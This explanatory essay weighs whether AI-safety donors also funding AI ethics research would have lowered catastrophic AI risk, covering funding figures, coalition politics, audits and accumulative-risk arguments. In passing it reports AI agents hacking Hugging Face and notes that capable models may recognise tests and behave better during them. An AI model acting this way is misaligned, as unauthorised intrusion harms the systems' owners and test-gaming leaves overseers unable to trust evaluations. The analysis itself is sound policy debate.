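# Whether Funding AI Ethics Research Would Have Reduced Catastrophic AI Risk

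## The two research fields, their funders and the question

AI ethics research studies the present harms of AI systems, such as bias, surveillance, poor labour conditions and lack of accountability. AI safety research aims mainly to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control and deliberate misuse that kills many people. For about a decade, the donors most worried about an AI catastrophe have funded safety research but little ethics research. Their main priority has been technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

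Some critics think this was a mistake even when judged by the donors' own goals. They argue that if the donors had funded both fields, catastrophic AI risk (the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or a comparable disaster) would now be lower. This is a counterfactual claim, and much of the difficulty in assessing it is working out which alternative past the critics have in mind.

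### One project from each field

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research was one of the two main outside organisations OpenAI asked to investigate. Redwood is a nonprofit laboratory whose research includes how to control a powerful AI system when nobody can be sure of its goals. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), helped Redwood get started. Its grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood's expansion, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

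AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society, explores how communities can have a voice in the way AI is built, deployed and used, starting with gatherings in public libraries across the United States. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists a $3 million award for the project. The same round included $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, to fund policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and $500,000 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with researchers based in the communities they study.

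Plenty of work falls between these extremes. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had thought only months earlier that the two terms were more or less synonymous. Researchers in both fields worry about manipulation, privacy and lost jobs, and see a need for independent audits.

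### How they came to have different funders

The donors became interested in AI in different ways. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the safety side to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but in 2005 it turned to the dangers instead. Together with Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, it supplied most of the early concepts, with modest funding from a few private donors.

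The larger share of the funding came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had set up a foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that instead of hiring staff for it, they partnered with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a separate project, which became Coefficient Giving. Its AI programme began in 2016.

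AI ethics has a longer and more scattered history, with origins in computing ethics, law, sociology and the study of science and technology. In the 2000s and 2010s, concern about autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias brought this work together. Leclerc writes in the blog essay *Closing the Gap* that universities, government agencies and progressive foundations funded it in small amounts. The foundations came to AI through an interest in inequality, civil rights or democracy, and had no particular reason to address human extinction.

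Leclerc argues that the split in funding created the split in research, but the dates fit this poorly. The safety field had its own institutions and vocabulary a decade before large donors appeared, so the money probably reinforced an existing division.

The division now shows up in the publication record. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties fall within one field, while 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Both numbers make the division look starker than it is, because about half the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used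 the vocabulary of both fields somewhere in their papers, and most papers in any discipline ignore neighboring disciplines.

### The money on each side

Existential-risk funders are donors who give to AI work mainly to prevent human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Open Philanthropy, the biggest of them, had granted $330 million for such work by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Funding then rose steeply. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting researchers), and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, including $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

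The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, is the best guide to the other donors. The amounts it lists add up to roughly $550 million given in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals are imprecise because some grants appear twice, when one listed funder gives to another, and a few of the forecasts are simple extrapolations. For example, the 2026 figure for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is double its figure for the first half of the year. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which is interested in AI's effects on young people as well as in catastrophic risk.

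The large sums for work on present harms are pledges by coalitions of foundations. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* records that ten foundations pledged more than $200 million in November 2023 to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes Humanity AI, launched in October 2025, as a five-year initiative of ten foundations. Six of those ten appear to have joined the 2023 pledge too, based on the member list in Cino and Perkins (2023), *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation*.

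Much of the $500 million will not pass through a common fund. Member foundations make "aligned grants" from their own budgets, such as the $10 million described in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. The pooled fund began with $8 million for twelve organisations in May 2026, and Humanity AI (2026) opened a further $10 million to applicants in September.

Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year if spread evenly. Coefficient Giving committed three and a half times that in one month. The $100 million overstates what the pledge will provide for ethics research, because Humanity AI's five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour, and security, and only part of the money will go to research on the harms of AI systems. But the pledges don't include funding from the universities and public agencies that have long supported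 ethics research.

The funding gap is also quite new. Open Philanthropy's $330 million between 2016 and 2023 averages a little over $40 million a year, which is not obviously more than the foundations were spending on AI by the end of that period. An argument about neglect based on 2026 budgets does not apply to 2018.

### What joint funding could have meant

Joint funding is a hypothetical policy in which existential-risk funders also paid for AI ethics research on a meaningful scale. People who disagree about it often have different policies in mind.

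The most modest option is a few bridging grants for projects that belong to both fields. Leclerc gives the example of a researcher who wants to use interpretability methods, tools for examining the inner workings of a model, to study how language models encode racial bias. Leclerc thinks safety donors would find the proposal too concerned with justice and the foundations would find it too technical. This is plausible, though the essay cites no rejected application. Such projects do exist in small numbers. In their scoring, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that tried to join the two fields' problems.

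A bigger commitment would be a fixed share of the AI budget every year, say 10%. The amount would vary widely by year. Ten per cent of everything Open Philanthropy had given by 2023 is $33 million, or about $4 million a year, enough for a few small teams. The same share is about $52 million for 2024 and 2025 together, and over $100 million for 2026, which would match Humanity AI's average annual funding.

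The most ambitious policy is a merged programme, in which one staff with one budget chooses projects for their bearing on both present and future harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour connecting the two fields' research problems, but they think connecting the fields' communities and worldviews may be neither feasible nor desirable. A merged programme would need all three. It would also need ethics researchers willing to take the money, which is far from certain.

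The date of the funding also matters. Around 2016, Open Philanthropy was just starting its AI programme and AI ethics was barely organised; the field's two main conferences began in 2018. A donor could have had great influence with very little money, but would have had few established groups to choose from and no way of knowing which would matter. There also seemed to be time. Häggström notes that as late as 2020 and 2021, people tended to estimate that AI capable of transforming society was decades away. By late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, both fields had their own leaders, loyalties and grievances. A donor starting then would have had more good projects to choose from, but far fewer years for friendships to form before legislators began drafting laws.

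Where the money would have come from matters just as much. Häggström offers a simple model of two neighbouring fields that draw on a common pool of funds or attention. If the pool is fixed, one field's gain is the other's loss, but if interest in one field enlarges the pool, both can gain. He was asking whether the rise of AI safety had hurt AI ethics, but the model also applies in reverse. If Moskovitz and Tuna had put $33 million into ethics research on top of everything they gave to alignment, alignment would have lost very little. If they had moved the $33 million out of alignment, it would have lost the grants nearest the funder's cut-off, which were presumably the weakest. How much that loss would have mattered depends on whether alignment research could have made good use of more money.

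"New" money is new only to AI, and could otherwise have gone to other causes. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Extra ethics grants might have reduced funding for either, a real loss that no estimate of catastrophic AI risk would include. Making new grants also takes staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is now the main limit on its work.

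### From a grant to a lower risk

A "yes" answer depends on a chain of causes. The donor must make the grants, and the grants must produce research or working relationships that would not have existed otherwise. The research or relationships must then lead to a law that binds frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI) or to a better evaluation (a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do). Finally, the law or evaluation must make a catastrophe less likely.

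In a hypothetical case, Open Philanthropy pays in 2017 for a team that audits hiring software. The team gets to know a few state legislators and, through its funder, a few alignment researchers. In 2024 all of them back a bill that requires developers to submit their strongest models to outside testing. The bill passes narrowly, and two years later outside testers catch a model that would have helped someone build a weapon. This sequence isn't absurd, but it would succeed only one time in eight if each of the three steps after the grant had an even chance of working, and less than one time in a hundred if each had a one-in-five chance.

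These donors are used to long odds when the stakes are high enough, so long odds alone don't rule out ethics grants. Alignment grants also face long odds, because the research has to succeed, a developer has to adopt the result, and the result has to work on models much more capable than those the researchers tested. A standard that excludes ethics grants could therefore exclude alignment grants too. If the two compete for the same money, the useful comparison is how much each reduces catastrophic risk per dollar. If the money for ethics grants is new, the useful comparison is between funding alignment alone and funding both.

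No single study can test the whole chain from funding to reduced risk. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction happens at most once, so there is no record of successes and failures to learn from. Even if no catastrophe comes, it is hard to credit any particular grant. There is also no natural comparison group, because Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the money in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures for 2025, and no donor of similar size backed both fields from the start.

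A dispute that Campos and Schiff recount shows how hard this is. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The dispute remains unsettled, even though it concerns a grant that Open Philanthropy actually made.

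Researchers can study the links separately. Histories of legislation show who got a bill passed, survey experiments measure how an argument affects public support, and technical work can check whether a test measures what its designers intended. Most of this evidence comes from other causes, other countries or other kinds of software, so applying it to joint funding takes judgement. No amount of evidence will settle all of the disagreement. Two people can accept the same account of how a law passed and still disagree about whether the campaign was worth any money, because one of them doubts that any law would restrain a developer in a race. Whether a law would do so is a crux, meaning a factual question whose answer would change someone's view of the whole matter.

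## The case that joint funding would have lowered the risk

The case for joint funding has to draw on texts that mostly argue for other things and say almost nothing about grants. Several essays urge the two fields to stop quarrelling and lobby together, and a few papers trace present harms and catastrophes to common causes. Together they suggest four ways ethics grants could have made a catastrophe less likely: by building a stronger alliance against industry lobbying, putting laws and agencies in place sooner, improving the tests of dangerous models, or reducing harms that could themselves grow into a catastrophe. These arguments are largely independent. For example, someone who thinks no alliance was ever possible can still believe that people who audit hiring software could have helped improve tests of dangerous models.

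### Allies against industry lobbying

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, recall that it also drew heartfelt criticism from researchers who were trying to limit AI's harm to society. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked harm the industry was already causing.

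Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in August 2024, in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, that quarrels like this one helped the companies. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which had stalled. A series of Senate forums on AI had produced a document with few firm proposals beyond more investment in the technology. ChatGPT may have caught industry lobbyists off guard, but they had since overtaken the advocates of regulation, who were busy attacking each other. When experts dismiss each other's warnings about extinction and bias, legislators have a good excuse to wait.

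Shakeel Hashim, who counts himself a member of the safety community, gave figures on the opposition's lobbying in Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Meta had thirty lobbyists promoting its AI agenda, and IBM had about ten working on AI full time. The watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory found that two-thirds of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. Hashim also noted that Meta's Nick Clegg wanted people to concentrate on current problems instead of speculative future ones, and he suspected that the company was happy to keep its critics divided.

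These figures show how strong the companies were, and a united opposition might still have lost to them. Hashim himself writes that both camps supported the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI, so the feud hadn't stopped them from backing the same measures. Their combined lobbying budget would also still have been small.

An alliance would have needed some other advantage, and Arnold and Toner suggest broad political appeal. The labour, racial and environmental harms that ethics researchers emphasise appeal to the left, while many people in the safety camp are closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks. A bill backed by both groups might win over legislators whom neither could persuade alone. Arnold and Toner say they know from experience that unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington. They give no example, but one may be the broad opposition to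 a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025.

### What the allies could have asked for

Arnold and Toner list six policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. The policies vary a lot in how much they would reduce catastrophic risk.

Measurement science is probably the most relevant area. In 2024 most published risk assessments relied on red-teaming, in which testers improvise ways of making a system misbehave. Red-teaming finds faults, but other laboratories can't reproduce its results. Without reproducible results, a regulator can't tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, or write a limit into law. Better methods would work equally well for measuring bias and for measuring how much a model helps people make bioweapons.

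Disclosure is a close second. Arnold and Toner want developers, explicitly including those of frontier models, to disclose training data, internal test results and risk management practices. The test results matter most for catastrophic risk, because a developer may know that a model has a dangerous ability for months before anyone else does.

The value of third-party audits depends on what the auditors examine. One proposal would require an outside auditor's certificate for at least some of the AI systems that federal agencies buy. Another would create a board to supervise the auditors, like the US board that oversees public companies' accountants. Auditing a welfare agency's fraud detector does not reduce the risk from a model that can design a pathogen. The same rules could matter a great deal if they gave auditors access to frontier models before release.

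Incident tracking would work as it does in aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the sort of event that investigators would record and study under a public incident system. Tracking would help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures came before it.

Public-sector expertise, meaning better pay, faster hiring and properly funded agencies, does little by itself, but the other policies depend on it. An agency can't use test results that nobody there can interpret. Liability looks weakest against the worst outcomes. Having to pay for damage gives a developer a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay, which is far less than the cost of a pandemic, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

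Nothing on the list would let a government stop a company from training or releasing a model. Arnold and Toner offer the list as a starting point and say it isn't comprehensive. Still, the omission is to be expected, because the list was chosen for agreement and so leaves out measures that only one camp wants. Some of those measures, such as limits on training, may matter most for preventing loss of control.

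### A common opponent

Gideon Futerman makes a broader argument for an alliance, which members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed in a thread JWS started (*JWS's Quick takes*, 2023). He argues that a few AI companies have gained the power to make decisions for everyone else with hardly any oversight, and that this power causes both kinds of harm. If so, the political remedy is to curb the companies, whether their systems are crude imitators of human text or close to superintelligence.

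The forum user harfe doubted that people worried about extinction would accept this, and thought that adopting it would mean giving up some accuracy. The doubt is reasonable. Concentrated corporate power explains why a company could release a biased or dangerous product over public objections. But a fully accountable company, with on-site regulators and unions on its board, could still train a system it couldn't control. Futerman's common cause accounts for much of catastrophic risk, but not the part that alignment researchers study.

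Arnold and Toner, Hashim and Futerman all want cooperation, but none of them asks a donor to pay for it. The case for joint funding is inferred from their case for cooperation, though it has some support. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers resent the money and attention going to existential risk, which they think comes at the expense of present harms. Some people concerned with existential risk deny that this imbalance exists. If money was one of the grievances, sharing it might have eased the dispute.

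Bristow and colleagues also say that when opinions don't divide people neatly into two groups, there are more "surprising validators", who can help each group understand the other. Early grants could have created some of these validators. An auditor who had shared an office with alignment researchers in 2018 would have been well placed in 2023 to tell other auditors that the fear of losing control of AI was sincere, even if the pause letter was a mistake.

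### Laws in place before the danger

Legislators tend to act on harm they can see. Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who said that governments shouldn't regulate AI until "some meaningful harm" was happening. Research on present harms can meet that standard by identifying a rejected job applicant or a wrongly arrested man and providing evidence of what the software did. Evidence that AI had caused extinction would come too late to be of use.

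Ethics research might contribute to safety even if the two fields don't get along. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, described how in a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. To deal with discriminatory AI or abuse of image generators, a country needs legal definitions of harm, ways for victims to seek redress, and officials to run the system. Once those exist, Casper thinks, they can also help screen and hinder the deployment of far more dangerous AI. Work on autonomous weapons could likewise lead to national and international laws on deadly AI.

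Suppose that in 2019 a legislature had responded to studies of biased hiring software by setting up an office with forty technical staff, the power to demand documents and a duty to test certain products before sale. Four years later, when general-purpose models began to raise worries about weapons and cyberattacks, the legislature would only have needed to widen the office's remit. Without the office, it would have had to recruit the staff, define the powers and fight over both when every large technology company had hired lobbyists. A bill in 2019 would probably have met less organised resistance, if Arnold and Toner are right that ChatGPT caught the lobbyists unprepared.

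The argument's weak point is whether these powers would carry over to frontier models. A law on hiring software regulates one use, and its tests compare how the software treats different applicants. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its most dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has sold it for any of them. An office that could inspect products only at the point of sale would have had no authority over a model that a company was still running internally. Legislators can adapt, as they did with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems by use, and negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. But they had to write those rules from scratch, and the earlier work helped mainly by providing a bill they could add them to.

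Casper also says this sort of bureaucracy is good only on the condition that auditing and slower progress are good. A reader who expects delay to let a more reckless developer take the lead would consider it a drawback.

It is unclear what existential-risk funders would have added. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics was unusually successful at winning policy attention for such a new field, and that government AI strategies very commonly include long sections on ethics. These funders could have backed a field that was already succeeding with policymakers, but it had got that far without them, and sections in strategy documents aren't binding. The lack of binding rules suggests that the useful grants would have funded the work between documenting a harm and enforcing a rule, such as legal drafting and training people for technical posts in government. Casper asks only that safety researchers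 engage much more with near-term problems, not that funders give grants to the people already working on them.

### Better tests of dangerous models

In an algorithmic audit, auditors, who are often outsiders, examine a deployed system for harm or legal compliance. They were testing software that recognised faces or ranked patients long before companies began testing whether models could help people make bioweapons. Supporters of joint funding argue that auditors had therefore already learned, when the stakes were low, about problems that evaluators of frontier models would later face at much higher stakes.

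One such problem is that an outsider can often send a product questions and record its answers, but can't see the training data, the internal tests or the version that the company plans to release next. Auditors had to work out what they could establish with each level of access. They also met companies that disputed their methods, withheld records or changed a product after a bad result, so that nobody could repeat the test. An auditor who had dealt with these problems a few times would know which access rights to request before agreeing to test a frontier model.

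Auditors also had practice with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A well-known audit found that a health system had used patients' past medical costs as a stand-in for how sick they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. A test of dangerous biology knowledge can go wrong in the same way. A model that answers 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly knows many facts, but it may not be able to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. A law that based its threshold on that score might restrict a harmless model or let a harmful one through.

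Arnold and Toner describe a field that needed this help. They found few reproducible ways to compare AI systems or measure how dangerous they were, and nearly all published assessments came from the systems' own developers, whose marketing staff could pick the numbers that looked best.

Grants would have lowered catastrophic risk by this path only if the auditors' methods worked on frontier models, evaluators adopted them earlier than they otherwise did, and a better test changed what a developer or government did. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give reasons for both hope and caution about the first condition. They write that many principles relevant to human survival have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and they expect fruitful collaborations. They also warn that a technique that works on today's systems but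 fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Audits could fail in this way because a capable model, unlike hiring software, may recognise a test and behave better during it.

Casper gives other examples of transfer, such as self-driving cars, which need ways to detect and handle unfamiliar situations, and recommendation systems, which need to separate what people want from what they merely click on. Both abilities would be useful for controlling more powerful systems. Self-driving cars are a weak argument for philanthropy, though, because car makers already have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes. The argument is stronger for recommendation systems, because a company may profit from the clicks, and stronger still for audits, which the audited company would often prefer to avoid.

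This argument supports funding more directly than the arguments about alliances or laws do, because a research grant can pay for better methods. Those methods would be useful even if researchers in the two fields went on disliking each other.

### When present harms become the catastrophe

Ethics research might also reduce the risk directly, if some present harms are an early stage of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains how they could be in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writing about extinction assumes a decisive event, in which a superintelligent system with the wrong goals quickly overpowers everyone. Kasirzadeh also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions interact and wear down the institutions that let a society absorb shocks, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

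Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots spread among people who no longer trust what they read. Each government is too busy with its own emergency to help the others, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

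This would matter to a donor because the risk of a permanent collapse is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance of a severe shock and *q* is the chance that society fails to recover from it. Safety research mostly tries to lower *p*. In an invented example, *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, so the risk is 2%. If work on surveillance, propaganda and economic insecurity lowered *q* to 15%, the risk would fall to 1.5%, as much as if safety research lowered *p* to 7.5%. This reasoning fails for a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligence that could defeat any society, because *q* would be close to 100% however healthy the society was.

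Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast harm can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains recovered. Kasirzadeh also responds to the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms, arguing that this is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early warnings. The paper leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie.

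The hypothesis also supports some kinds of ethics research much more than others. The 2040 scenario includes engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, which existential-risk funders already worry about. The traditional AI ethics concerns that contribute most to the scenario's catastrophe are surveillance, manipulation and job losses. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications, and it is hard to see how a biased credit score would help bring down a civilisation except by adding slightly to general distrust.

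Kasirzadeh comes closer than the other writers to making a claim about resources, by calling for safety research to give equal attention to how social harms compound. The recommended work is mostly simulating how harms interact and watching for signs of instability. A donor who followed this advice strictly would fund people who model cascading failures before people who audit hiring software.

Critch and Krueger argue that if AI becomes much more powerful, ethical failures in how people govern it could threaten human survival, just as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public. Their argument doesn't require harms to accumulate. They say that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk, and that people don't usually count fairness, accountability and transparency as safety problems.

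Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a model's score, the applicant can't find out why, and no employee has the authority to overrule the decision. This harms one person. The same lack of accountability could have enormous consequences if a model ran a national power grid or a missile-warning system and people could neither learn its reasons nor intervene. On this view, research on how to contest the bank's decision is practice for a problem that will become far more serious.

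How much this supports joint funding depends on how similar the solutions are. A right of appeal works for loans because applicants survive a wrong decision and have time to contest it. A missile-warning system would need a human able to intervene within minutes, which is closer to control research than to consumer law. Critch and Krueger decline to rank the twenty-nine research directions they discuss, and they don't say who should pay for any of them.

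### The council with two minorities

In the thread that JWS began, JWS wrote on 5 November 2023 that Open Philanthropy should respond to people who portrayed it as a sinister cabal. Another member, titotal, replied the next day that ethics researchers were hostile because they thought people worried about extinction ignored their concerns and were making present harms worse. titotal's proposed remedy was solidarity and help with those harms. David Mathers asked what this would involve. He thought kind words alone wouldn't achieve much, and that anyone who wanted to spend effective altruists' money on present harms would first have to show that it did more good there than elsewhere.

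Titotal, who admitted to being on the "near term risk" team, thought this view was too zero-sum and gave the example of a council where 30% of members worry about present harms, another 30% worry about extinction, and each group wants its own policies. Neither group gets anything if they spend their time attacking each other, but if they combine their policies in one bill, they have 60% of the votes and can pass both sets.

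With a hundred members, each group's 30 votes are 21 short of a majority, while their combined 60 are nine more than they need. If ten of the 60 defected, the bill would get 50 votes and fail. The example also assumes that the groups don't overlap. If ten members belonged to both, the alliance would have only 50 votes. Each group must also prefer the combined bill to no bill. An ethics researcher who believes that talk of extinction is industry propaganda may see the other half of the bill as helping the companies, and vote against the whole bill.

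Arnold and Toner's six policies already appeal to both camps, so neither has to give anything up, and the two sides mainly need to notice that they agree. The groups in Titotal's council want different things and have to trade, so each must trust the other not to abandon its half of the bill when the lobbyists offer a compromise. Years of working together, some of it on grants from the same donor, might have built that trust. Titotal thought the best time to build it had been several years earlier, and that distrust had since become entrenched.

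In reply to titotal, harfe said that the council didn't match reality very well, and that titotal still hadn't said what the bridge-building would consist of. harfe asked whether effective altruists should spend money on present harms and, if so, why. One possible reason was that another grant to AI ethics research would do more good than another grant for bed nets or for research on extinction. The other was that the money would win the sympathy of people who cared about present harms, so that both groups could pass regulation later. The direct response was a link to Futerman's essay, which harfe found unsatisfying because it mostly argued for working together, and harfe had never disputed that.

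The arguments about testing and accumulative risk can in principle meet harfe's first standard. If they are right, ethics research would have produced knowledge that safety research lacked, and a funder can compare that knowledge with what another alignment grant would have produced. The argument about laws rests partly on the value of the research and partly on its political use, since a study of biased software may be good research and also give legislators a reason to act. The argument about alliances rests mainly on sympathy. That is a legitimate reason to fund research, because coalition partners often do each other favours, but a funder then has to compare the grant with cheaper favours. Titotal's example of a missed opportunity came in 2020, when Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Titotal could find no prominent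 effective altruist on a list of her supporters, and adding a name to it would have cost nothing.

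## The case that it would have done harm or made little difference

Opponents of joint funding disagree about how much effect ethics grants would have had. Some fear the grants would have made AI safety a partisan cause, which implies a large effect. Others think the useful work already had funding from other foundations, so the grants would have had almost no effect. A critic can't fully hold both views about the same grant, but either is compatible with the simpler objection that money spent on ethics research is not spent on alignment.

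### Money that alignment would have lost

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by how much was at stake, how little other people were doing and how much a donor could achieve. Karnofsky, who led the organisation in 2016, applied these criteria to AI that year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. He worried most about misuse and accidents. He gave lower priority to lost jobs and growing inequality because he thought society would probably have time to respond as they developed, they were less likely to become a global catastrophe, and they were somewhat less neglected. He knew of only one other private donor funding work on the most severe risks on a similar scale, Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

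The dilution argument follows from this ranking. In 2018, a team studying why AI systems exploit loopholes in their goals might have had nowhere else to apply if it lost its grant, while a team auditing hiring software could have tried a university, a government agency or several foundations. Moving money from the first team to the second would therefore have taken away funding that nobody else would have replaced.

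Karnofsky's ranking allows for some work on present-day systems. He thought questions such as how to prevent the misuse of surveillance and drones could be a starting point for policy on more powerful AI, though he didn't discuss bias or accountability.

The loss to alignment might also have been permanent. Many people can share some kinds of research, but other kinds have to happen in order because each step depends on the last. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which making human-level AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of those divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at once. The other hundred consist of four lines of research that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, research that starts two years late will not be finished in time, and no later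 donation could make up the delay.

The post is about research that speeds up AI, which leaves fewer years for the slow work. For grants, the model is less worrying than it looks, because the slow work needs only four people. If a donor took a tenth of the budget from everyone else, the only work lost would be work that later money could fund. But nobody in 2017 could have known who the four were. If a 10% cut fell at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of them lost funding. A good grantmaker would do better than chance, unless the most original research looked the least promising.

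The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, points out that early work can set a field's course and help it grow, but that people working early can't see which problems will matter. This nearsightedness affects both AI ethics and alignment research, since an auditor in 2016 knew as little about today's models as an alignment researcher did.

Ethics grants would not have diluted alignment funding if they came from new money, or if alignment researchers couldn't have used more. Karnofsky wasn't sure in 2016 that he would find very large grants to make that year, which weakens the argument that ethics grants would have taken money from alignment. But he also said that senior staff time was scarcer than money, which suggests that the grants could have taken staff time from it. A grantmaker who spends three months getting to know the people who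 audit welfare software can't spend those months looking for alignment researchers, even if the money for the audits is entirely new. The donor could hire a specialist in AI ethics, but somebody senior would still have to choose the specialist and review the grants.

The harm would also depend on which alignment work lost funding. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, but that the judgement to choose good directions and turn vague worries into precise questions remains scarce. If so, AI can now redo with little effort much of the programming that a donor might have given up in 2018, but it can't so easily replace a young researcher who left the field that year and would have had excellent judgement by now.

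*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) argues that political will is the main constraint, rather than research. Forty current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but nearly 500 haven't. If political will is the main constraint, losing some alignment research seems less serious. But the argument does little to support funding ethics research, since a donor who wants legislators to understand the danger can pay people to brief them.

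### Allies with enemies of their own

Even a donor with unlimited money would have had to consider the politics. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, has made the most sustained case that alliances hurt AI safety. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) looks back at two years in which safety advocates tried to use the attention ChatGPT had brought them. In Europe, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Industry and right-wing parties disliked the Act's major concessions to civil society groups. When the whole bill nearly failed, safety advocates ended up defending it alongside those groups, and Leicht thinks they will struggle to separate their contribution from the rest of the Act.

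Leicht sees a similar danger in California, where the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Opponents could easily portray the union as protecting its members' jobs. The bill failed, and he expects its opponents to organise faster next time because they now know each other.

Leicht can't show what would have happened without the allies. In Europe, the alternative may have been no rules for general-purpose models. He notes that in California, academics who favour open-source AI and companies outside the leading group kept opposing SB 1047 even after substantive concessions. They would presumably have opposed it without the actors too.

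Another of his complaints supports an alliance. A law against future dangers tends to be unpopular because it creates paperwork at once and makes nobody's life noticeably better for years. If the same bill had let rejected job applicants find out why software had turned them down, voters would have had something to like about it immediately.

In February 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the situation had become worse. He wrote that politicians associated safety policy with Democrats closely enough for it to suffer retaliation, but not closely enough for Democrats to fight for it. He warned against "poisoned wins", such as those gained by siding with environmentalists against data centres or with threatened industries against automation. He argued that winning in a state legislature would do little to restrain the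 biggest developers, and that opponents would blame safety advocates for every unpopular clause in the same law.

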